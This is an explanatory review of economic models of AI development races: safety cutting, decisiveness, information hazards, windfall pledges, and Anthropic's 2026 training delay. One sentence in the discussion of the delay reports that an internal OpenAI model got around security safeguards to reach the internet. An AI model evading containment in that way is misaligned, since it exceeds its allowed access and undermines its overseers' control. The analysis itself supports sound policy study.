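These calculations assume that each company chooses its speed once, so it cannot offer to stay slow for as long as its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speed at any moment. When the firms are level, both pause if their AI is not too far beyond the safety threshold, and both race if it is further ahead. In this model, firms can therefore hold back without an outside rule, but they may have to start before capabilities have moved far ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing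 can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum speed of AI development.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic provided a real case of one company holding back in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. In the part of his announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the pause would last at least six weeks and was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more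 than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model implies the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. This is much less than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one stage of training but continued its other research.

The same distinction affects Anthropic's chance of winning the prize. With Gan's value of κ, finishing six weeks behind two otherwise level rivals would lower that chance from 33 percent to 31. Finishing three days behind would lower it by less than a fifth of a percentage point. A delay of a few days also gives safety research very little extra time, so the benefit has to come mainly from what Anthropic improves during the six weeks. The AI Futures Project's estimate does not measure those improvements.

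Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects restraint to spread in a way that these models leave out. In this "Race to the Top", responsible practices attract talented recruits, and other companies copy them to compete for staff. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This could work well for publishing safety research or letting in outside evaluators. It is less convincing for speed, because a company that copies a rival's slower pace also gives up some of its chance of the prize.

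The events so far don't show whether one company's restraint slows another. Lotz notes that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models, but it did so in September, before Anthropic's delay, and after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this wait to achieve more than the training delay. If it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about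 two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

A rule for all American companies would still leave out foreign competitors, as Gan's common rule does. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

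### Four models of the number of firms

Much of the disagreement about numbers comes from what each model holds fixed when another firm joins and from whose precautions determine the risk.

| Model | Held fixed as firms join | Whose safety counts | Effect of more firms on disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity and the range of capability | The winner's | Usually up; it can go down if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high |
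| Polborn | The keenest player's prize and the decisiveness of the contest | The most reckless player's | Down from two players onward if the prize is at most 1; with larger prizes, the worst number can be three or more |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | Any firm can cause a disaster that harms all | Up, because more of the pool goes to speed |
| Gan, baseline | Each company's computing power, and the industry's total hazard at a given speed | Every company's | Up, until the companies can go no faster |
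| Gan, fixed hazard per company | Each company's computing power, and its own hazard at a given speed | Every company's | Up from one to five companies in the calibration, although each company slows down beyond three |

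## Winner-take-all prizes and how much a small lead decides

Whether a team gains from cutting safety depends on how much better winning is than losing, and on how much a small cut raises its chance of winning. The original model varies the first factor through enmity, but luck plays no part in who wins. Later models add luck, which shows how much of the danger in the original model comes from the size of the prize and how much from the rule for awarding it.

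### A prize and a lead in one example

Two teams start at full safety. Team A has capability 0.8 and team B has 0.5, so A leads by 0.3. B could catch up with A by cutting its safety level from 1 to 0.7. The value of that cut depends heavily on m, the decisiveness in the logistic formula introduced earlier.

| Enmity | Decisiveness, m | B's chance of winning, before and after | B's payoff, before and after |
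|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43%, then 50% | 0.43, then 0.35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.2%, then 50% | 0.002, then 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.2%, then 50% | 0.80, then 0.75 |

In the first row, B hates to lose, but giving up almost a third of its safety raises its chance of winning by only seven percentage points. In the second row, the same cut raises B's chance from almost nothing to even. In the third row, the cut is just as effective, but B has little reason to catch up because it would get most of the benefit of A's success anyway. Catching up is worthwhile only when the prize is large and a small lead is likely to decide who gets it.

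### The original model with luck added

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, includes the original as a special case. Two states draw capabilities between 0 and μ and choose safety levels, with the same payoffs as in the original. In the basic version, only the winner's safety level matters, so the winner's weight, w, is 1. The only change is that the logistic formula determines the winner.

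*Racing to the precipice* models the limit of infinite m, where luck plays no part. When capabilities are public, both the safety levels and the payoffs approach those of that original model as m grows.

The effect of m is easiest to see when the teams have the same capability. If their safety levels are also equal, a small cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by mε/4, because m/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at even odds. Each extra win is worth es. The cut also makes the team's existing wins, half of all races, less safe by ε. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

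s = 2/(em), or s = 1 if em ≤ 2.

When enmity is 1, equal teams keep full safety if m is 2 or less. Their chosen safety level falls to 0.5 at m = 4, 0.2 at m = 10 and 0.02 at m = 100.

Enmity and decisiveness appear in this formula only as a product, so halving either one has the same effect. In Polborn's model, α and the prize π also appear as a product, in the numerator of the risk formula. The prize and decisiveness therefore magnify each other's effects. If m is infinite, shrinking the prize doesn't help, because equal teams choose no safety at all unless their enmity is exactly zero.

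### Does more decisiveness always mean more risk?

When teams know no capabilities, the published formula is

s = μ/(2eq), or s = 1 if that is smaller.

Here q is the probability that a team's capability still lies between 0 and μ after luck randomly raises or lowers it. A smaller m means more luck and a lower q. When m is infinite, there is no luck, q is 1, and the formula is the original one for two teams. At μ = 1 and enmity 1, q is 0.86 when m is 10, which gives a safety level of 0.58. When m is 5, q is 0.73 and the safety level is 0.69.

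The next table gives the average disaster risk when μ and enmity are both 1. The first column of risks uses this formula. The other two come from solving the teams' conditions numerically, a calculation that is not in the article.

| Decisiveness, m | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 31% | 47% | 52% |
| 10 | 42% | 60% | 66% |
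| No limit | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Much of the danger in the original model thus depends on its assumption about luck, because the same hostile teams with the same capabilities all keep full safety when m is 1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues state as a proved result that risk always rises with m in the first two conditions, unless the risk is zero. In the first condition, this follows directly from the formula because q rises with m.

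The private-information result needs more caution, because the published formula behind it seems to be exact only when m is infinite. If μ is close to zero, all teams have almost the same capability, so a team learns nothing by finding out its own, and the formulas for no information and private information should agree. But at enmity 1 and m = 4, the no-information formula gives a safety level of 0.5, as the equal-teams formula does, while the private-information formula gives 0.35. The likely cause is that the private-information formula adds luck to the teams' capabilities, whereas in the model luck acts on their scores, which are closer together.

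The risk still rises with m when the game is solved directly, as the table shows, so the main conclusion appears sound. But the published formula overstates the risk under private information. For m = 5 it gives 56 percent instead of 47, which is enough to change whether private or public information looks worse.

#### Why the public case is weaker

When all capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher as m goes to infinity than as m goes to zero, so the risk need not rise with every increase in m. In their simulations, it rises steeply at first and then falls slightly once m is above about 20.

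An example with two teams shows how this happens. At enmity 1, each team's best safety level is 1 divided by the product of m and its chance of losing, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this rule when the leader is 0.3 ahead.

| Decisiveness, m | Leader's safety | Second team's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 57% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 62% | 55% |
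| 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 71% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 82% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 96% | 73% |
| No limit | 0.30 | 0.00 | 100% | 70% |

At m = 20 the second team has given up nearly all its safety and still wins almost one race in five, usually with disastrous results. As m rises further, the second team stops winning and the leader's safety hardly changes, so the race becomes a little less dangerous. The average risk across all pairs with μ = 1 follows the same pattern, reaching about 71 percent at m = 20 and m = 50 and then falling to 67 percent.

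The most dangerous race with public capabilities is therefore one in which a small lead usually decides the winner, but a desperate team that is behind still wins occasionally. The original model is slightly less dangerous than this.

### Decisiveness in the race for the atomic bomb

Nobody has measured m for a real technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring what competitors believe about m from how certain they sound about how to develop the technology. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. It was unclear how much an extra dollar or physicist would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission.

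By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the remaining work on the atomic bomb would take. Spending on its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, then rose sharply and reached 0.4 percent of national income by 1944. The programme went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

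The timing fits the model, but it also fits another explanation. The United States entered the war in December 1941, so defeat by a German bomb became much more frightening during the same months, which counts as a rise in enmity in the model. Because enmity and decisiveness magnify each other, a single episode in which both rose cannot show which mattered more. People could also be certain that a bomb was possible without being certain that the team slightly ahead would finish first.

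The example does support the narrower point that teams act on how much they believe a small lead matters. Exaggerated confidence about rapid progress could therefore make them cut safety even if luck will decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn policymakers against such hype for this reason. They add that a state might cut corners merely because it believes its rival thinks a small lead will decide the race.

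### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan removes the prize for speed from the model of the three AI companies described earlier, then solves the model again to show how much difference the prize makes.

The decisiveness of their contest, κ, is modest in the baseline. A company that arrives a year before two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together. This could describe a market in which customers can switch to a later and better product, but not a race in which the first to finish is certain to take everything.

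Gan removes the contest by setting κ to zero. One company still wins the whole prize, but as if by lottery, so arriving early does not help. The catastrophe probability falls from 75 percent to 12 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. In this model, a winner-take-all prize does little harm as long as speed does not affect who wins it.

Smaller changes in decisiveness (κ) matter too. If κ is half as large, the companies put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent, take 29 months instead of 18, and face a 49 percent risk. If κ is twice as large, they go as fast as they can and the risk is 81 percent.

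#### Why the order of removal matters

Removing the contest closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. But Gan shows that this share depends on what else is still in the model, so the figure does not establish that the contest causes almost all of the avoidable danger.

Racing differs from the common rule because of two forces, the contest and the hazard externality, and Gan removes each one separately. As before, the hurdle in the table is the cut in cumulative hazard needed to justify another month of delay.

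| Forces at work | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the externality first lowers the risk from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders.

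The shares differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard it creates acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from a better chance at the prize. Removing either force first removes most of the danger, because neither creates much danger alone.

The contest and the externality are easier to compare by hurdle than by probability, because the order in which they are added doesn't change the factor by which each multiplies the hurdle. The contest multiplies it by 11, from 0.25 to 2.75 without the externality or from 0.75 to 8.3 with it. The externality multiplies it by 3, with or without the contest. By this measure, the contest is the stronger force in the baseline.

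But Gan chose κ to fit an assumed research share, so the figure of 11 is not a finding about real companies. The method would also count any other reason to hurry, such as prestige or a company's belief that it is safer than its rivals, as part of the contest. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the risk of a full-speed race is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when done first and 20 percent when done second. The average is 44 percent, so the externality then explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

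#### The same speed from different causes

Like the equal-teams formula, Gan's racing condition multiplies decisiveness, κ, by the prize's share of the industry's value, π. A large prize that depends only weakly on speed can therefore produce the same race as a smaller prize that depends on it strongly, and an observer cannot tell the two cases apart from the companies' speeds alone. With κ fixed, cutting the prize from three times a company's other value to an amount equal to it halves π and lowers the risk to 49 percent, the same result as halving κ.

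Policymakers can therefore make the prize smaller or weaken the link between a lead and the prize. Gan analyzes an extreme version of the second approach, in which every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each company's research also moves all the others forward, so each bears the whole hazard that its work adds, and the externality disappears too. The companies slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

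In practice, publication would achieve less, because a delay before release gives the publishing company a head start, and any research it keeps private brings back the reason to hurry. The result also leaves out foreign competitors, which is a serious omission because they could use the published findings. A measure that slows three American companies might therefore speed up a developer elsewhere.

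### A pledge to share extreme profits

Other proposals would change the size of the prize. The best known, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), proposes that AI firms promise to donate a significant part of any profits so large that a firm could not earn them without a fundamental breakthrough that transforms the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm done by the AI that earned it.

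The windfall clause proposal was mainly about fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 report by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, adds the clause to the original race model and finds that it could also make the race safer.

#### What the pledge changes

Two numbers describe a pledge. The pledged share, τ, is the part of the prize that the winner gives away. The donation enmity, d, measures how firms feel about the causes that receive it. At d = 0 a firm values the donation as highly as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. If the winner's safety level is s, the expected payoffs become

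winner: (1 − τd) × s

loser: [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)] × s.

Without the factor s, the difference between the two is (1 − τ)e. The pledge shrinks it because winner and loser value the donated part equally, whoever earned it. Dividing this difference by the value of a safe win, as in the enmity ratio, gives the enmity that now governs the firms' choices:

effective enmity = (1 − τ)e / (1 − τd).

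The race is otherwise unchanged, so the original solutions still hold with this number in place of e. The pledge lowers effective enmity whenever d is below 1, which raises safety unless the firms are already fully safe. If d is 1, the firms regard the donation as worthless. The prize and everything they would lose in a disaster then both shrink, so their choices stay the same.

For example, suppose that capabilities are public, the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 1 and donation enmity is 0.2.

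| Pledged share | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Second firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 74.5% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by pledging to give away almost three quarters of its winnings. With this pledge it is certain to avoid a disaster, whereas without it the leader would survive only 30 percent of the time. A larger pledge would leave the leader with less and make it no safer.

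#### When firms would sign

A firm might hope to benefit from its rivals' pledges without making its own. The 2021 model prevents this with an assurance contract, under which the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. Each firm then compares a race in which all have pledged with one in which nobody has.

Suppose first that firms decide before they know anyone's capability, but expect all capabilities to become public during the race. If they pledge everything, effective enmity is zero, every race is safe and each firm gets 1 − d. They sign if this is more than their expected payoff without the pledge. With two firms, enmity 1 and μ = 1, that expected payoff is 0.17, so firms sign as long as d is below 0.83, even if they like the cause only slightly better than a disaster.

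In a safer race, with enmity 0.5 and μ = 2, two firms sign the clause only if d is below 0.42. With five firms the limit rises to 0.67, because the race is more dangerous and each firm is less likely to win. Firms would then sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than gave it to the chosen causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds the same pattern for higher enmity and lower μ, so firms have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous.

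In theory, signing a pledge early also costs a firm only a small part of its expected earnings, because most firms will never earn such profits.

If firms decide after all capabilities are known, the leader has the most to lose. It will agree to a pledge just large enough to secure full safety if

d ≤ 1/(1 + s),

where s is the safety level it would choose without a pledge. A leader at 0.3 accepts any d up to 0.77. A leader with a lead so large that it would be fully safe anyway gains nothing from signing, and loses something unless it values the donation as much as the money.

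#### Would a signed pledge last?

That comfortable leader might also back out of a pledge it made early. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues that firms would rarely want to back out once they learn their positions, since late pledges are often easier to agree on than early ones. But a firm that would accept some new pledge might still not keep the old one.

In the model's race with two firms, enmity 0.5 and μ = 2, both firms would sign a full pledge with d = 0.4 at the start. Under the pledge the leader gets 0.6. Without it, the leader would get more than 0.6 whenever its lead exceeds 0.3. This happens in 72 percent of races, so the eventual leader would usually be better off if the pledge lapsed. In the more dangerous race, with enmity 1 and μ = 1, the leader would be better off without the pledge in only 16 percent of cases. The pledge is therefore more stable in the more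 dangerous race, where it is also more useful, but it would need enforcement in milder races.

The 2021 report cites a concern from the original proposal that enforcement might fail once a firm has transformative AI, because the firm could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The model also assumes that firms can divide the prize. That is reasonable for profits, but a state that wants military superiority cannot easily share it.

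Some companies have begun to make similar promises. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, reported in October that Anthropic had pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund and that OpenAI was among the companies exploring ways to share profits. These plans may do good in other ways, but judging by the model, they would hardly affect a race. If every firm in the example above pledged 5 percent of its winnings, effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.96 and the leader's safety level would rise from 0.30 to 0.31.

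## What teams know about each other's capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that the risk of disaster rises as teams know more about capabilities, whether their own or their rivals'. They describe this as an information hazard, a term co-author Nick Bostrom had introduced for the harm that true information can do. The table gives the disaster risk for two teams.

| Enmity | μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
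|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |

In the top two rows, every increase in knowledge adds risk. In the bottom row, teams that know only their own capability are in more danger than teams that know everyone's. With two teams, this happens at any enmity below 1, as long as μ is small enough. At an enmity of 0.9, for example, public information is safer than private information whenever μ is below about 1.44. Armstrong and colleagues say that this can happen when μ and enmity are both low, which suggests a narrower range.

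### Why ignorance is safest

Two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows its own or the other's capability. If each learns its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that number, so a team with the highest possible capability, 1, still chooses 0.5 and any other team chooses less. Under the formulas, even the strongest possible team is no more careful than it would be without knowing its capability, for any number of teams and any enmity up to 1.

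As in the earlier solution, weak teams are unlikely to win, so they risk little by cutting safety, and their cuts put pressure on stronger teams to do the same. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has an even chance of beating its rival, so it has more to lose by cutting safety than a team that knows it is weak.

### Why learning about a rival can help or harm

In the earlier example, where enmity and μ are both 1, team A has capability 0.8. It chooses a safety level of 0.4 if it knows only its own capability, and 0.3 if it also knows that team B has capability 0.5. If A knows that B has only 0.2, it leads by 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. Learning B's capability therefore makes the race safer when B is far behind and more dangerous when B is close.

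Private and public information are equally safe when the weaker team has 1/(1 + e) of the stronger team's capability, where e is the level of enmity. Public information is safer when the weaker team has less than this share, and riskier when it has more. If μ is small enough that no team reaches full safety, the weaker team has less than this share in half of all races at enmity 1, and in two thirds at enmity 0.5. At enmity 1, the gains and losses in safety from public information cancel on average, so the two conditions carry the same risk. At lower enmity, the gains are larger than the losses, so public information is safer on average.

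A larger μ shifts the balance because safety cannot rise above 1. Once the leader is ahead by e, a larger lead adds no safety, while a narrow lead is as dangerous as before. At enmity 1 and μ = 10, a race with private information is dangerous only if both teams have a capability below 2. This happens in 4 percent of races, with an average risk of one third, so the overall risk is 1.3 percent. With public information, a race is dangerous whenever the lead is below 1, however capable the teams are. This happens in 19 percent of races, with an average risk of about one half, so the overall risk is 9.7 percent.

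If μ rises tenfold again, to 100, the risk falls to a hundredth of its value with private information but only to about a tenth with public information. In general, Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n with private information, because it arises only if all n teams are weak, and to 1/μ with public information, because one close rival is enough to create it. The difference is very large when many teams compete. With five teams, enmity 1 and μ = 10, their formulas give a risk of 0.5 percent with private information and 22 percent with public information.

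### The threshold, and an error in print

For two teams and a μ of at least 1 + e, the disaster risk is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) with private information and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) with public information. Public information is therefore riskier when

μ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e).

This works only for enmities up to about 0.62. At higher enmities, the two risks become equal at a μ below 1 + e, where a different formula for private information applies.

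*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the reply to the original paper, has the same expression with a cube, (1 + e)³, in place of the square. The cube remains in the journal article by Emery-Xu and colleagues. It must be a mistake, because at enmity 1 the printed formula gives a threshold of 3, yet public information is already riskier at μ = 2, with a risk of 41.7 percent against 33.3 percent. The table compares the two versions, with the correct threshold found numerically where the formula above does not apply.

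| Enmity | Correct threshold for μ | Threshold with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.07 | 4.47 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.42 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 2.84 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The error is largest for hostile teams. At enmity 0.9 and μ = 2, the printed formula implies that publishing capabilities makes the race safer, but under the original model's formulas, publishing them raises the risk from 30 to 38 percent.

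### Does luck reverse the result?

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main argument does not depend on that formula. They accept that public information can push close rivals into a race to the bottom, but note that it also lets teams that are far apart discover this and compete less. They argue that the second effect outweighs the first if small leads matter less, so the information hazard exists only in highly decisive races.

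Their evidence is a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9. Public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness, m, is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. The switch comes at the same point in the 2022 draft and in the published article. Emery and colleagues also give numbers from either side of it. At m = 4 the risk is 36 percent with private information and 31 percent with public information, and at m = 7 it is 45 and 47 percent. (They list the enmity for these numbers as 0.2, which seems to be a slip, because solving the public-information race at 0.9 reproduces their result for m = 4.)

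There are two reasons to doubt the switch. First, without luck, the simulated race gives a risk of 49.5 percent under both private and public information, a tie that Emery-Xu and colleagues mark on the graph in their August 2023 draft. A modest error in either risk could therefore decide which condition looks worse. Second, as the previous section showed, their formula for private information overstates the risk when luck plays a part.

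The next table adds a calculation that is not in the article, a direct solution of the private-information race. It finds the safety level at which no team gains by changing its level slightly, with luck affecting the scores as the model specifies.

| Decisiveness, m | No capabilities known | Own capability known, published formula | Own capability known, solved directly | All capabilities known |
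|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | about 37% | 47% |
| No limit | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Public information is now riskier at m = 4 as well as at m = 7, so the reported switch between them disappears. Luck even seems able to make private information safer where it was previously riskier. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 1, public information is much safer in the original model, but adding luck with m = 10 lowers the risk to about 31 percent with private information and 35 percent with public information. This is probably because teams with private information have similar scores, so the same amount of luck affects their ranking more.

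A few calculated cases do not rule out a reversal for other values of μ, enmity and m. But the switch at m = 6 weakly supports the view that openness about capabilities is safer when research is unpredictable.

The claim that no information is the safest condition holds up better. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a proof that it is never riskier than private information. The proof uses the doubtful formula, but the direct solutions support its conclusion. For the comparison with public information, the 2022 draft has only graphs for a few extreme values of enmity and μ. Emery and colleagues infer from these that the result is general. In the original model, where luck plays no part, the result follows from the risk formulas.

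### Secrecy and display in the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with technology races between states. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that the United States would have had less reason to hurry if both sides had known the real numbers.

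The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is their example of the opposite danger. President Eisenhower had given low priority to the speed of the American satellite programme. The Soviet launch in October 1957 was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

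These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are poor tests of the model. Khrushchev's boast was false information, not a lack of information, and building more missiles is different from taking fewer precautions when building them. Sputnik may also have made Americans mind coming second more, which would count as a rise in enmity.

Germany's atomic bomb program is a clearer example of hidden weakness. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

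### What follows for disclosure

The best condition in the original result requires developers not to know even their own capability. No policy can make a company forget its own test results, so the result is not a case for secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this condition as a lower limit on knowledge, since real developers have at least some idea of how to build the technology. The practical choice is between private and public information, and which is better depends on μ and enmity.

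Armstrong and colleagues draw the same distinction in their advice. They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They doubt that outsiders could do much to control what teams know, and they add in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust, and so with any agreement that depends on it. That drawback could outweigh the benefit of secrecy, because in the original model an agreement to keep full safety removes all of the risk, while making information private instead of public at enmity 1 and μ = 2 removes about a fifth of it.

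The result also applies only to information about capabilities. Teams in the model choose their safety levels without seeing one another's choices, so the result gives no reason to hide safety test results, accident reports or security practices. It doesn't cover a single company that discloses on its own either, because all teams in the model have the same kind of information, which comes from outside rather than from their own choices. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this as a limit of their own version, because states can choose to boast, hide or spy. Spying can also speed up development, and they cite an estimate that it brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

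### Hidden progress makes restraint harder

When developers can respond to one another over time, each needs to know whether the others are still holding back. A model in which each developer chooses only once leaves out this use of information. Fudenberg and Koh study it in a version of their model where a company's new AI stays hidden inside the company for a fixed lag before deployment makes it public.

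Suppose two firms advance together at the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed, and each takes six months to notice when the other speeds up. If one secretly switches to top speed, it will lead by three months of full-speed development when its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but if both go equally fast, the lead is permanent. A longer lag makes cheating more rewarding, so the threat of a race deters it less.

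How much the lag matters depends on the danger:

- If the risk of disaster is low, mutual restraint fails at any lag, because each firm would rather race than hold back together.
- If the risk is intermediate, restraint can last only if the lag is shorter than some critical length.
- If the risk is high enough, restraint can last at any lag, because a firm prefers to hold back without any threat from its rival.

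The critical length is sensitive to the risk of disaster. The following figures are not in the paper. They apply its formula to the profit and discount rates from one of its examples, assuming a constant rate of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety. Restraint is impossible if that rate is below 0.5 and possible at any lag if it is 1 or more. In between, the longest lag that allows restraint is 0.09 of the model's time units at a rate of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Firms that face a moderate danger therefore need to see each other's progress very quickly for restraint to be possible.

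Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. To do this, they suggest using evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff of METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI. Openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because a race by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag.

The disagreement with the original model is smaller than it looks, because the two models allow different uses of the same information. In the original model, a team moves only once, so it can use news of a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed, so they can also use the news to check whether a rival is keeping a promise. The same disclosure may serve both purposes, so its form matters. An evaluator might confirm that each company is keeping to an agreed pace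 without publishing how far ahead any of them is. That would give Fudenberg and Koh's firms most of the information they need, while revealing less of the information that makes a close race dangerous in the original model.

### Publishing the research itself

Besides revealing how capable it is, a company can give its rivals the findings behind that capability. As the previous section described, full and immediate publication removes the race in Gan's model of three AI companies. Each company then contributes a third of the shared progress and a third of the shared hazard. The benefit and the danger from its own work shrink in the same proportion, so it weighs the benefit of an earlier arrival against all of the added danger.

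The original model seems to imply the opposite. If sharing made all teams equally capable, the lead would be zero, and with public information and any enmity above zero, the leader's safety level would be zero too. The models differ because equally capable teams in the original model can still get ahead by cutting safety and keep the gains to themselves, while in Gan's ideal case anything a company gains by hurrying reaches its rivals at once.

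Partial publication could therefore be worse than publishing everything or nothing. Companies that share last year's findings but keep this year's private would be closer in capability and could still pull ahead. Gan does not claim that companies would stay transparent without enforcement.

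## Whose safety level causes the disaster, and other disputed assumptions

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But real projects often run dangerous tests before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American satellite programme, which had a failed launch in December 1957 and a successful one two months later. If every attempt carries some risk, a team that later loses the race can also cause the disaster.

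### When the loser's safety counts too

Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by averaging the two teams' safety levels:

chance of no disaster = w × s(winner) + (1 − w) × s(loser).

The winner's weight, w, is 1 in the original model and can fall to 0.5, where both teams' safety levels count equally. Polborn's rule departs further from that model because the most reckless player alone sets the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

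The effect of w is easiest to see when teams know no capabilities. As before, a small cut of ε in one team's safety wins it some extra races, each worth es. The cost of the cut is different. In the half of races that the team wins, the cut makes the outcome less safe by wε. In the half that it loses, the cut makes the rival's success less safe by (1 − w)ε, and the team values that success at only 1 − e. The total cost is ε/2 × [w + (1 − w)(1 − e)], and the bracket simplifies to 1 − e(1 − w). Setting gain equal to cost gives

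s = μ[1 − e(1 − w)] / (2eq), or s = 1 if that is smaller,

where q is the adjustment for luck from the section on prizes and equals 1 if there is no luck. The table gives the disaster risk without luck.

| Enmity | μ | w = 1 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 38% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Risk rises as w falls because part of each team's care benefits only its rival. At enmity 1 and w = 0.5, half of the benefit of a team's precautions comes in races it loses, where it gets nothing whether or not there is a disaster. Each team therefore relies on the other to be careful. Economists call this a public-good problem, and Emery-Xu and colleagues compare it with air pollution. Countries have cut sulfur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides since 1985, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this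 to each country keeping more of the benefit of its own sulfur cuts.

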